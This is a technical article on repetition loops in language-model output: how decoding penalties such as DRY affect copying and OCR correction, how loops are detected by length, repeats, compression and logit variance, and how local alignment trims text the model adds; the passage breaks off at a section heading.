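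Chen and Wang added penalties to top-p sampling at 0.9 and counted how many of 150 artificially repeated texts were still stuck in a loop at the end. The ranges cover ten of their eleven models and leave out Gemma-2-2B, whose loops were much easier to break.

| Penalty | Behaviour during a loop | Texts still locked |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, 1.0 | constant | 77–100% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | grows, then stops | 56–99% |
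| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | bounded | 31–99% |
| Frequency, whole text | keeps growing | 0% |

The full-length frequency penalty appears to work best, but it does so by penalising every common word. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for lists and records, a penalty of only 0.1 lowered the share of requested items the model produced from 66% to 43%.

### Banning repeated phrases

A ban on repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens, targets phrases instead of single tokens. If $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$ is the text so far, the rule is

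$$z'_v = -\infty \quad \text{if } (y_{t-n+1}, \dots, y_{t-1}, v) \text{ has already occurred}$$

and the logit stays as it was otherwise. No loop can survive this, but neither can a legitimate phrase of n tokens that occurs twice.

How much a ban on repeated n-grams harms the text depends on n. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on whether two recordings have the same speaker. A penalty of 1.15 and a ban on repeated 4-grams cut its rate of repeated three-token phrases from 0.277 to 0.036, but the score for how well its reports matched the evidence fell from 0.740 to 0.678, because the reports reuse the names of voice features. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) compared n = 8 with n = 32 on mathematics problems and chose 32. A ban that long leaves ordinary phrases alone, but it lets a loop repeat up to 31 tokens before blocking it.

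In a copying task, the ban on repeated n-grams must apply only to the output. If it also covers the scanned page in the prompt, the model can't copy any n consecutive tokens from the page.

### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a softer version of the phrase ban. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe it as a penalty on any token that would extend a passage already in the context. If the last $M$ tokens match an earlier passage that continued with $v$, then

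$$z'_v = z_v - \lambda\, b^{\,M-a} \quad \text{if } M \ge a$$

with usual settings of $\lambda = 0.8$, $b = 1.75$ and $a = 2$. The penalty is 0.8 after two matching tokens, 4.3 after five and 70 after ten.

On its own, DRY's penalty would damage tables and dialogue, which repeat their punctuation by design. DRY therefore has sequence breakers, which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It never penalises a breaker, and it stops counting the match when it reaches one. In the structured-text test of Weidmann and colleagues, DRY penalised tokens that the format required at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them.

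The breakers also cap the penalty. If the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has $g$ tokens, the match can never be longer than $g - 1$, so Chen and Wang get a maximum of

$$\lambda\, b^{\,g-1-a}$$

For $g = 6$ this is 4.3, no matter how many copies there are. A record such as "port": "Leith" has only a token or two between its quotation marks and colons, so a loop of such records gets no penalty. The same should apply to short lines in scanned registers, indexes and price lists.

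To test the cap, Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every $g$ tokens of repeated sentences. Among the texts that locked under top-p alone, DRY left all 387 locked at $g = 2$, 61% at $g = 6$ and 0.2% at $g = 8$. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 texts. In free generation by six models, 199 loops survived DRY, and none had more than seven consecutive tokens without a breaker.

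### Counting copies

Their repair counts how often the same continuation has occurred and ignores breakers. Let $c$ be the number of earlier places, within the last 4,096 tokens, where the same 24 tokens came before and $v$ came next. The count term subtracts

$$\lambda \cdot 3^{\,c-2} \quad \text{if } c \ge 2$$

which is 0.8 at two earlier occurrences, 2.4 at three, 7.2 at four and 65 at six. The strongest preference for a loop they measured required a penalty of 37.6. Chen and Wang tested the count term both alongside DRY's own penalty, a combination they call DRY-C, and in place of it:

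| Result | No penalty | DRY | DRY-C | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and records looping to the limit, five models, of 1,800 | 319 | 150 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 94% | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B, harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 83% | 69% | 69% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83% | 78% | 78% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50% | 39% | 39% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, requested copying, of 160 | 126 | 29 | 18 | 76 |
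| Llama-3.1-8B, requested copying, of 160 | 120 | 17 | 10 | 62 |

The count term solves the problem it was built for, but it doesn't undo DRY's losses of 2.5 to 14.2 points in mathematics, because those come from the penalty on match length. That penalty starts at the third repeated token, and derivations constantly repeat expressions. On one problem, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. The same model got 85 MATH-500 problems wrong because of DRY, and it ran out of tokens on 58 of them.

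The count term alone keeps the accuracy, but on four of the five models it produced 4.2 to 6.5 points fewer of the requested list items than DRY did, because DRY's length penalty also pushes a model towards new items.

### Two evaluations of DRY that disagree

Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY barely lowered Llama-3-70B's test scores. The model scored 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it, and its scores on a general knowledge test and a conversation test also stayed about the same. A multiplicative penalty lowered the GSM8K score to 88.4%, and a ban on repeated 4-grams lowered it to 81.2%.

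One known difference is the look-back range, which was 1,024 tokens in their tests and 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. When Chen and Wang reran MATH-500 with a 1,024-token range, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points but stayed 9.2 below its score without DRY, and Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. MATH-500's harder problems can't fully explain the difference either, because the smaller models also lost 2.5 and 5.1 points on GSM8K.

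That leaves model size as the most likely cause. A stronger model usually gives the right token a higher probability, so a penalty of the same strength changes its choice less often, and the Gemma 4 programs show the same pattern. Output length may also matter, because a short answer contains little earlier text to match. Weidmann and colleagues list a limit of 256 tokens for their main evaluation, while Chen and Wang allowed 8,192. Neither paper ran a small and a large model under the same conditions, so this is still a guess. For a model of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the figures for models of that size are the better guide.

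### What penalties do to copying

Chen and Wang also asked two models to repeat a given text, for example by writing the same sentence five times or putting a fixed line in every item of a list. The models completed 91% and 95% of these requests without DRY, and 12% and 10% with it. In ten other tasks, where every record had to contain the same note of more than 25 tokens, both models scored zero with DRY. They put extra spaces into the later copies, which broke the match.

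Weidmann and colleagues also tested exact-copy prompts and report that DRY reduced repetition on them. They measured repetition as the share of tokens that extend a repeat of an earlier passage of at least four tokens. Correct tokens in a copying task do this too, so a lower share may mean a worse copy. I don't count this result as evidence that DRY is safe for copying.

DRY searches the whole context, including the prompt, so in post-OCR correction it penalizes the model for copying correct text from the page even once. Suppose a page contains the correctly scanned line "The captain then ordered supper for all hands", with one token per word. Once the model has copied the first six words, DRY subtracts 7.5 from the logit of "all", which divides its odds by about 1,800. If the model still outputs "all", DRY subtracts 13.1 from the logit of "hands". Correcting an OCR error interrupts the match,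 so DRY would penalize the cleanest lines most.

The count term should be much gentler here. The page in the prompt counts as one earlier occurrence and the penalty starts at two, so the model can copy the page once without penalty. If it starts the page again, the penalty applies and triples with each further copy. This follows from the formula, but nobody has tested it on scanned pages, and the term would still penalize a page with a refrain or a repeated form.

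In common software, the multiplicative penalty also applies to tokens that appear in the prompt. Staruch and Graliński ran three models on grammar correction in English, German and Ukrainian, under greedy decoding, with penalties above and below 1. A value below 1 encourages the model to reuse tokens. In all 27 combinations of model, set-up and language, the best value was below 1, and precision, the share of the model's changes that were right, rose by up to 11.75 points. Values above 1 produced more changes and more wrong ones. I expect the same in post-OCR correction, which is a similar task. However, a value below 1 also encourages the model to reuse its own output, which could plausibly make loops more common, and the study didn't measure loops.

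Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Copying Is Hard* that models make surprisingly many mistakes in exact copying even without a repetition penalty, either replacing a token in the middle or running past the end of the passage. Their add-on finds the output's position in the source, then raises the score of the next source token in the middle of a passage and lowers it near the end. With the add-on, the same models produced exact copies about 35% more often than without it.

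### Settings for copying and for open-ended writing

For scan correction, the evidence points to greedy decoding or a narrow beam with every penalty switched off:

| Setting | Copying and correction | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | about 1 |
| Top-p | no effect at temperature 0 | 0.9 to 0.95 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 1.0, set explicitly | 1.0, or at most 1.1 |
| Presence and frequency penalties | 0 | 0 |
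| Ban on repeated n-grams | off | off |
| DRY | off | on if a small model loops |

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) used the same settings in its string-copying tests: temperature 0, top-p 1 and, for the model that offered one, a repetition penalty of 1. It helps to specify these values explicitly because a program's defaults may differ. A mild penalty also does little to prevent loops. In the *Typhoon OCR 2* tests, a penalty of 1.1 reduced the number of looping pages only from 64 to 56, and its developers warn that it can suppress correct repeats, such as the same digit in several table cells. If some pages still loop with these settings, rerunning them at a higher temperature is better than applying a penalty to the whole collection.

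In open-ended writing, DRY has the best evidence among the penalties. Human judges blindly compared text from the same model with and without DRY. They preferred the DRY text for avoiding loops in 48% of cases and the other text in 7%, with no clear difference in fluency. For long lists and records, adding the count term removes the loops that DRY misses, though for now it exists only as Chen and Wang's modification of llama.cpp. For long reasoning and mathematics on small models, the count term alone or no penalty works better.

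## Spotting loops by length, repetition counts and compression

Some outputs will loop whatever the decoding settings, and reading ten thousand pages to find them is impractical. Checks on length, repetition and compressibility take little compute and can find most loops. However, they can also flag pages whose source text is itself repetitive, and they rarely catch fluent text that the model has added.

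### Length

The software that runs a model usually reports whether an output ended with the end token or hit the length limit. Hitting the limit doesn't prove looping, since the text of a dense page can be that long. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a page as looping only if the output hit the limit and also contained repeated n-grams. They gave 496 pages of Brazilian Portuguese to models that read page images, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. By this rule, DeepSeek-OCR looped on 22.0% of the pages, GLM-OCR on 11.7%, Qwen3-VL-8B on 5.7% and olmOCR-2-7B on 1.4%.

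A model that rarely loops can still transcribe poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on only 0.6% of the pages but scored 0.549 for transcription quality, compared with 0.925 for the larger of the two models that Cardoso and colleagues released.

Checking for outputs that reach the length limit also misses loops that end on their own. When Chen and Wang used their count term without DRY's own penalty, 92 of 1,800 outputs contained a loop, but only one ran to the limit.

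Comparing the output's length with the input's catches some runaway text. According to Kanerva and colleagues, Boros and colleagues (2024) trimmed any corrected text that was more than 1.5 times as long as the original. Trimming by length is crude because it can leave half a page of excess in place, and if the model put a long preamble first, it cuts real text from the end. The comparison works better for flagging suspect outputs.

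A threshold of 1.5 is also loose for scan correction. In the English collection that Kanerva and colleagues used, the OCR text had 4.7% more words than the correct text, and in their Finnish newspapers it had 2.6% fewer. A reasonable first guess would be to flag outputs longer than 1.2 times the input, and those shorter than 0.8 times for missing text. Some good corrections will still fall outside that range. Kanerva and colleagues had already dropped 8.6% of the English pages because large parts of the OCR and correct texts didn't match, for example where the OCR software had apparently tried to transcribe a picture. A good correction of such a page is much shorter than its input.

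Counting characters is better than counting tokens, because garbled words usually split into more tokens than correct ones. In translation, the normal length ratio depends on the two languages, so the thresholds have to come from existing translations.

### Repeated spans and frequent phrases

Chen and Wang counted an output as looping if a span of at least 4 tokens occurred at least 5 times in a row and covered at least 60 tokens. A 4-token span must therefore occur 15 times, and a span of 12 tokens or more only 5 times. A simple program can check for repeats by comparing every token with the one $P$ places earlier, for each possible loop length $P$ (Chen and Wang went up to 400 tokens). If $4P$ tokens in a row match, the same $P$ tokens have occurred five times in a row.

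This rule detects only exact copies, so it misses a loop in which one word changes in each copy. *Nougat* (2023), which introduces a model that converts images of scientific papers into marked-up text, reports outputs that alternated between two sentences with occasional changes of wording. In lists of references, the model sometimes numbered its repetitions.

Counting the most frequent n-gram is more tolerant, because the copies don't have to be adjacent or complete. If a model writes "[31] Smith, J. Collected papers." and then the same entry as [32], [33] and so on, the full entries never match exactly because the number changes, but the phrase "Smith, J. Collected papers" soon has a very high count.

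A phrase's count in the output is only useful when compared with its count in the input, since a parish register may have "buried in the churchyard" in every entry. But OCR errors make the input's count too low. Suppose the phrase occurs 12 times on the page and the OCR text has a character error rate of 7%. The phrase has 24 characters, so if errors fall independently, each occurrence is intact with probability 0.93^24, or about 0.18. The OCR text then contains about two intact copies, while a perfect correction contains twelve. A rule that flags any output with at least twice the input's count would flag the perfect correction.

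A fixed margin, such as twenty more occurrences than in the input, is safer. A 12-token loop that runs for 3,000 tokens repeats its phrases 250 times, so it would still stand out. Published error rates for this comparison are hard to find, so users should first test it on pages with known text.

### Compression

A compression program replaces text that it has already seen with a short pointer to the earlier copy. Loops therefore shrink to almost nothing, and the compression ratio, the original size divided by the compressed size, measures how repetitive a text is. This is roughly what happens to the ferry sentence with zlib, a common program that uses the same method as gzip:

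| Copies of the sentence | Characters | Compressed bytes | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 59 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 109 | 62 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 164 | 62 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 549 | 64 | 8.6 |

Compression doesn't shrink the first copy, because a short sentence has little to reuse and the format adds a few bytes. The next nine copies together add only about five bytes.

The speech recogniser Whisper treats a ratio above 2.4 as a failure. Here the third copy crosses that line. On a full page it takes far longer, because the normal text dilutes the loop. Suppose the ferry sentence is the last line of a 2,000-character page that on its own has a ratio of 1.7, and suppose that the sentence has 12 tokens, one per word and one for the full stop. The checks then fire after this many copies:

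| Check | Sentence alone | Last line of a full page |
|---|---|---|
| Length above 1.5 times the input | 2 | 20 |
| Compression ratio above 2.4 | 3 | about 17 |
| Chen and Wang's repeat rule | 5 | 5 |

The repeat rule doesn't depend on page length, and neither does the compression test if it covers only the last few hundred characters.

A compression threshold set for short texts also gives false alarms on long ones, because ordinary English compresses better as it gets longer. Gzip shrinks a whole novel by a factor of about 2.5 even when the novel contains no loops. Whisper's limit suits the text of 30 seconds of speech and shouldn't be applied to a chapter.

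### Whisper's retries

Whisper combines the compression test with a procedure for decoding again. It transcribes long recordings in 30-second segments and uses its own predicted timestamps to decide where the next segment starts, so a bad transcript can also spoil the one after it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) gives the steps:

1. Decode the segment with a beam width of 5 at temperature 0, using the log-probability as the score.
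2. Reject the result if its compression ratio is above 2.4 or its average log-probability per token is below −1.
3. After a rejection, decode again at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0.
4. Treat the segment as silent if the model gives its "no speech" token a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability is also below −1.
5. Give the model the previous segment's transcript as context, but only if the temperature in use is below 0.5.
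6. Force the first timestamp to fall within the first second, because the model sometimes skips the opening words.

The two tests in step 2 catch opposite faults. The log-probability test rejects text to which the model assigned low probability. Its threshold of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37. Tokens in an established loop have probabilities close to 1, so the loop passes this test, and Whisper needs the compression test to catch it.

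OpenAI's researchers added the steps one at a time and measured the word error rate on seven sets of long recordings. These are three of the sets and the average of all seven:

| Step added | TED talks | *Late Show* clips | Interviews in African American English | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only | 3.95% | 5.16% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Beam width 5 | 4.16% | 5.71% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
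| Retries at higher temperature | 4.16% | 5.71% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Silence detection | 3.56% | 4.61% | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| Previous transcript as context | 3.42% | 6.16% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| First timestamp within one second | 3.51% | 5.26% | 19.1% | 10.0% |

The row for retries is identical to the row above it on all seven sets. If retries had changed even a few transcripts, some digit would probably differ, so this may be a copying mistake, or both rows may include retries. Either way, the best-known paper on detecting loops and decoding again reports no measured benefit for that step, although it calls the temperature schedule crucial for reliable long transcripts.

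The gains from the other steps are modest and uneven. Beam search made transcription slightly worse on the TED talks and the *Late Show* clips, and using the previous transcript as context also made it slightly worse on the *Late Show* clips. Even with every step, Whisper sometimes looped, dropped words at the edges of a segment, or wrote a transcript unrelated to the audio.

### Nougat's test on the model's own scores

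Nougat looped on 1.5% of its test pages, and more often on documents unlike its training data. Its developers noticed that the loops usually followed a mistake by the model. They put random wrong tokens into the training text to teach the model to carry on after an error, which reduced failed conversions of unfamiliar documents by 32%.

Their detector ignores the text and uses the logit of the top token at each step. It works in two stages:

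1. Compute the variance of these top logits in every window of 15 tokens.
2. For each position, compute the variance of those window variances from there to the end of the output.

The detector flags the output if the variance of the window variances drops below 6.75 and stays there. In normal text the model's confidence varies from token to token, so the window variances differ widely. Invented window variances of 9, 2, 14 and 5 have a variance of 20.25, well above the threshold. In a loop the scores vary less, and window variances such as 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 have a variance of 0.0125.

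Because the test doesn't compare words, it can catch the alternating and self-numbering loops that exact matching misses. Its threshold won't carry over to other models because the test value depends on how widely the logits spread. Doubling the spread makes the first-stage variances four times as large and the second-stage value sixteen times as large, though adding a constant to every logit changes neither. The test also needs the logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

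*LOCR* (2024) describes a later document reader and reports results from the same detector on 2,000 papers in subjects the reader was not trained on. The detector flagged 1.3% of the pages in quantum physics and 1.8% in marketing. These rates exclude any loops it missed.

### Stopping a loop while the model is writing

Letting a loop run to the limit wastes computing time on other pages as well as the looping one. Cardoso and colleagues timed three batches of OCR requests, 30 at a time, then recalculated the times as if each looping request had taken as long as an average normal one. Without loops, the batches would have taken 4.2 minutes instead of 7.3, 19.5 instead of 21.7, and 10.8 instead of 11.2. Loops had therefore made the first batch about 74% longer.

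The worst batch was affected so badly because its loops were still running almost three minutes after the last normal page had finished. Loops also occupy memory, which can slow the pages processed alongside them. In the three batches, normal requests took 15% to 71% longer on average while a loop was running.

Nougat's detector can run during generation, when it checks only the last 200 tokens and uses half the threshold. It runs again on the whole output at the end.

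*Stopping Runaway Generation* (2026), from the document-processing company Tensorlake, describes a method that checks the text instead. It searches the most recent output for exactly repeated strings and stops the model when one string has repeated many times and fills most of that stretch. A further check separates empty table cells from real text, because the loops it targets are mostly endless blank rows in half-filled forms. The company reports that the time for its worst pages fell from over 60 seconds to between 10 and 20, though that includes a recovery step, and it gives no error rates.

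Tensorlake tuned its detector to avoid false alarms, accepting more missed loops, because stopping a good page loses text while missing a loop only wastes time. That is right for a detector that discards the rest of the page. If a flag only sends the page to a second run, a false alarm does little harm, and more sensitive thresholds make sense.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, combine several weak signals. Their system monitors the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

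- fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct
- the text compresses to less than 12% of its size (a ratio above 8.3 in Whisper's terms)
- the top token has had a probability above 0.9 for at least six steps in a row

LoopGuard acts when two of the three are present and a further test confirms that the model has stopped producing anything new or that the end of its text is repeating. It then deletes the repeated part from the model's stored intermediate results, along with much of the earlier context, and lets the model continue.

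On prompts built to cause loops, two models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters looped in 93.5% to 100% of outputs under greedy decoding, and in 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. In a separate comparison, using the confidence signal alone left 35.4% of outputs looping and often triggered too early, since a model can assign high confidence to harmless text. The benchmark defines a loop by the same two thresholds for variety and compression that trigger the guard, which probably makes the result look slightly better.

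The detector seems to need adjusting for copying tasks, for two reasons. A model that is correcting a page gives most tokens a very high probability because it is copying them, so the confidence signal would be on much of the time and one other sign would be enough for a warning. The remedy would also be harmful, because the model needs the whole page in its context to copy it. The detector is still usable if the software stops the output and flags the page instead, but it can miss longer loops. A repeated paragraph with more than 51 distinct tokens passes the variety test, and it won't repeat often enough within 256 tokens to trip the compression test.

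Reasoning models often repeat a paragraph with slight changes. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used a second model to compare paragraphs by meaning and marked those that were nearly identical to an earlier one. Because this is too slow to do during generation, they trained a small classifier to detect these repeats from the reasoning model's internal state at each paragraph break. When the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row, the software stops the output and prompts the model to finish its answer within a fixed number of tokens.

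The classifier agreed with the labels 90% to 94% of the time at temperature 0, and 78% to 94% at temperature 0.6. With a 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 0, the method shortened answers to GSM8K by 25%, and accuracy went from 90.0% to 90.5%. It shortened answers to graduate-level science questions by 54%, and accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At temperature 0.6, it shortened answers by only 3% on GSM8K and 14% on the science questions.

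Xie and colleagues argue that a model rarely recovers once it starts repeating. Their figures support this at temperature 0, where 82% to 98% of the paragraphs the 7-billion-parameter model wrote after the cutting point were near-copies. At temperature 0.6, the share ranged from 77% on GSM8K to 14% on a harder mathematics contest, so some of the cuts removed new text.

The classifier needs access to the network and separate training for each model. It also checks only at paragraph breaks, and a scanned page may have hardly any. It is a good idea for long reasoning, but for scan correction the repeat rule does the same job with much less effort.

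### Pages that really repeat

Repetition tests flag litanies, ballads with refrains, price lists and registers even when the model has copied them perfectly. The natural remedy is to run the same tests on the input and flag the output only if it is much more repetitive.

That works unless the OCR software looped first. Source Library's *translation collapse* describes about 11,800 Tibetan pages whose machine translations had failed. In a sample, 87% had OCR text that was already a loop. The OCR model loops on liturgical text full of mantras and can repeat a single syllable for twenty thousand characters instead of transcribing the page. A faithful correction of that text would be just as long and repetitive, so its length ratio would be about 1 and its phrase counts would match the input's. A cap on characters per page catches such cases if it is set to suit the document, since a large newspaper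 page can hold twenty thousand characters but a leaf of a prayer book can't.

### Fluent text that doesn't repeat

The invented sentence "The passengers dined at the harbour inn and returned the next morning." has 70 characters. After the single ferry line, it makes the output 2.3 times as long as the input, and the length check flags it. At the end of a 2,000-character page, it adds 3.6%, which is within the normal difference between OCR text and correct text. No span repeats, no phrase count rises, and the compression ratio hardly changes. The probability test is unlikely to help either, because a model assigns high probability to this kind of continuation.

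Comments added by the model, such as the lists of corrected errors that Llama models wrote for Kanerva and colleagues, also pass the repetition and compression checks because every line is different. A model can skip a paragraph and invent another of the same length, which leaves the length ratio at exactly 1. To find such text, the software has to align the output with the page.

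## Aligning the output with the input and cutting what does not match

Local alignment finds the stretch where the output and the page match best, so it is a good way to find text that a model has added before or after the answer. When Kanerva and colleagues cut everything outside that stretch, Llama-3.1-70B went from adding errors to scanned text to removing 38.7% of its errors. But the method can leave a loop in the middle of a page and doesn't detect missing text, so it needs a further check.

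### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn one text into another. "Tlie" becomes "The" in two edits, for instance by replacing "l" with "h" and deleting "i". For an input $a_1 \dots a_n$ and an output $b_1 \dots b_m$, let $D_{i,j}$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of one and the first $j$ of the other. Then

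$$D_{i,j} = \min\bigl(D_{i-1,j} + 1,\; D_{i,j-1} + 1,\; D_{i-1,j-1} + [a_i \ne b_j]\bigr)$$

The bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they are the same. The three options are deleting $a_i$, inserting $b_j$, and pairing the two. Turning $i$ characters into nothing takes $i$ deletions, so the first column is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and so is the first row. A program fills in the rest row by row:

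| | (nothing) | T | h | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| l | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| i | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 2. Retracing the choices that led there gives an alignment that pairs "T" with "T", "l" with "h" and "e" with "e" and leaves "i" unpaired. Deleting "l" and replacing "i" with "h" also takes two edits, and such ties are common. They matter for EditVeto, which reverts single edits, because the aligner's choice among tied alignments determines where each block of changes begins and ends, as Fonseca Cacho notes.

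The OCR reading of the ferry sentence is 5 edits away from the correct text. If the model puts "Here is the corrected text:" in front of the correct text, the distance rises to 32. Edit distance shows that something is wrong but is a poor guide to where. The alignment with the fewest edits pairs the "i" of "Tlie" with the "i" of "is" in the preamble, because that saves one edit. Edit distance counts 28 added characters the same whether they form one block or are scattered over the page, so the alignment can split the preamble.

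### Global alignment

Biologists developed better scores for comparing proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. Needleman and Wunsch (1970), in *A General Method Applicable to the Search for Similarities*, looked for the alignment with the highest score, where matches add to the score and a gap penalty is the cost of leaving a stretch of one sequence unmatched. This is global alignment, because it has to account for both sequences from beginning to end. In its simplest modern form, with a penalty $g$ for every unmatched character, the recurrence is

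$$G_{i,j} = \max\bigl(G_{i-1,j-1} + s(a_i,b_j),\; G_{i-1,j} - g,\; G_{i,j-1} - g\bigr)$$

where $s(a_i,b_j)$ is the score for pairing two characters, such as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The first row and column are $0, -g, -2g$ and so on. The final score stands in the bottom right cell, and the program retraces its steps from there.

Needleman and Wunsch showed why alignments need a gap penalty. They compared two related proteins, human β-hemoglobin and whale myoglobin, then repeated the comparison ten times with the hemoglobin's amino acids in random order. With no penalty, the real pair had 63 matching amino acids, but the alignment needed at least 35 gaps, and the shuffled versions still had 55.6 matches on average. With a penalty of 1 for each gap, the real pair scored 38 and the shuffled ones 27.8. Without a gap penalty, almost any two sequences match quite well, including a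 scanned page and a comment about it.

### Opening and extending a gap

A preamble or a loop is a single fault that adds many characters at once. The penalty should therefore be high for starting a gap and low for making it longer. If opening a gap costs $o$ and each further character costs $e$, a gap of $n$ characters costs

$$o + (n-1)\,e$$

Kanerva and colleagues used $o = 1$ and $e = 0.5$. "Here is the corrected text:" has 23 characters without spaces, so its penalty is 12 as one gap and would be 23 as 23 separate gaps.

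The program now needs to know whether a gap is already open at each position, so it fills three tables instead of one. $H$ holds the best score of any alignment that ends at characters $i$ and $j$. $E$ holds the best score if output character $j$ is unmatched, and $F$ the best score if input character $i$ is unmatched:

$$E_{i,j} = \max(H_{i,j-1} - o,\; E_{i,j-1} - e)$$

$$F_{i,j} = \max(H_{i-1,j} - o,\; F_{i-1,j} - e)$$

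$$H_{i,j} = \max(H_{i-1,j-1} + s(a_i,b_j),\; E_{i,j},\; F_{i,j})$$

This shortcut comes from Gotoh (1982), *An Improved Algorithm for Matching Biological Sequences*. Earlier programs that allowed gaps of any length had to try every possible length at every cell, which took about $M^2N$ steps for sequences of lengths $M$ and $N$. Because the penalty for extending a gap by one character doesn't depend on the gap's length, Gotoh's method only compares opening a gap with extending one, which takes about $MN$ steps.

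Park, Choi and Yang (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Data-Aided Channel Estimation with Large Language Models for MIMO Systems*, used global alignment with this kind of penalty to find which letters a language model had left unchanged when correcting wrong letters in text received by radio. A receiver can use the unchanged letters as reference points when it estimates how the radio channel distorts the signal.

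A match scored 2 and a mismatch −1, and a gap cost 2 to open and 0.5 to extend. When the model changed "awound" to "about", the alignment was

| Received | a | w | o | u | n | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | a | b | o | u | – | t |

with a score of 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 − 2 = 2. Without alignment, a change of length like this one shifts every later letter by one place, and a letter-by-letter comparison breaks down for the rest of the text. In their simulations at the weakest signal, 14.12% of the received bits were wrong at the start. Reusing the unchanged letters lowered that to 14.06% without alignment and 13.59% with it.

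### Local alignment

Global alignment can go wrong at the ends of a text. Suppose the input is "He left at nine." and the output is "Here is the corrected text: He left at nine." The right alignment leaves the 28 characters of the preamble unmatched and pairs the rest. But the "He" of the input also matches the first two letters of "Here". If the program pairs those and leaves the next 28 characters unmatched, it gets the same score, and cutting everything before the first matched character removes nothing.

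Smith and Waterman (1981), in *Identification of Common Molecular Subsequences*, solved a more general problem, which was to find the most similar pair of segments in two long sequences. Their method needs two changes to the global version. The first row and column of the table are all zero, and no cell can fall below zero:

$$H_{i,j} = \max\bigl(0,\; H_{i-1,j-1} + s(a_i,b_j),\; E_{i,j},\; F_{i,j}\bigr)$$

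A zero means that including the text so far would not raise the score, so a new alignment can start here. The program finds the highest-scoring cell in the table and traces back from it until it reaches a zero. The alignment leaves out everything before that zero and after the highest-scoring cell, without penalty.

In the "He left" example, the right alignment now scores 13, one for each character of the input, because the preamble comes before the alignment starts. The wrong alignment contains the preamble as an internal gap, so it scores 13 − 12 = 1.

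Smith and Waterman's example compared two short RNA sequences of 14 and 13 letters. Their method aligned "GCCAUUG" from one with "GCCUCG" from the other, with five matches, one mismatch and one gap, and ignored the rest of both sequences.

A model's additions mostly come before or after the answer. Local alignment does not penalize unmatched text in these places, so the program avoids no penalty by spreading its matches into them.

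### A loop, step by step

Take the input "a b c d" and the output "x x a b c d c d c d". The model has added a short preamble, copied the input, and then repeated its last two letters twice. With a match score of 1, a mismatch score of 0 and gaps that cost 1 to open and 0.5 to extend, the table $H$ is:

| | x | x | a | b | c | d | c | d | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
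| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | **4** | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

The highest cell is the 4 at the first "d". The program traces back from it through 3, 2 and 1 to a zero under the second "x". It keeps "a b c d" and cuts the preamble and the loop.

An alignment could also match all four letters by taking "a b" from the first copy and "c d" from the last, but it would have to skip the "c d c d" in between. The penalty for that gap is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which reduces the score to 1.5. The last "c d" scores 2 on its own, so the bottom right cell shows 2.

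If the gap penalty is zero, the two alignments both score 4. Six alignments then match all four letters, and only one of them ends in the first copy. The program's tie-breaking rule determines which one it returns, so it could easily keep the whole loop. Any positive gap penalty is enough to remove a loop that follows a complete answer.

### The removal step of Kanerva and colleagues

Earlier work on post-OCR correction removed excess text with hand-made rules. According to Kanerva and colleagues, Boros and colleagues trimmed the output by length and deleted parts of the prompt and phrases that the models often added. A list of such phrases has to cover every phrase a model might add, in every language it might use. Alignment does not need a list because it only checks whether the text matches the page.

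The procedure of Kanerva and colleagues has three steps:

1. Align the model's output with the OCR text, character by character, using local alignment. Opening a gap scores −1 and extending it −0.5.
2. Ignore whitespace and the "-" character, so that different line breaks and split words don't affect the result.
3. Find the first and last aligned characters and keep the output between them. Delete everything else.

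A simple way to do the second step is to delete those characters from copies of both texts and record each remaining character's original position. The program can then use these positions to cut the original output, leaving its spaces and line breaks intact.

The paper doesn't give its scores for matches and mismatches. Kanerva and colleagues used the aligner in Biopython, a free library for biologists, whose *Pairwise sequence alignment* documentation lists defaults of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The examples here use those values. Users should set the scores explicitly, because the mismatch score matters a lot.

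### What the removal step achieved

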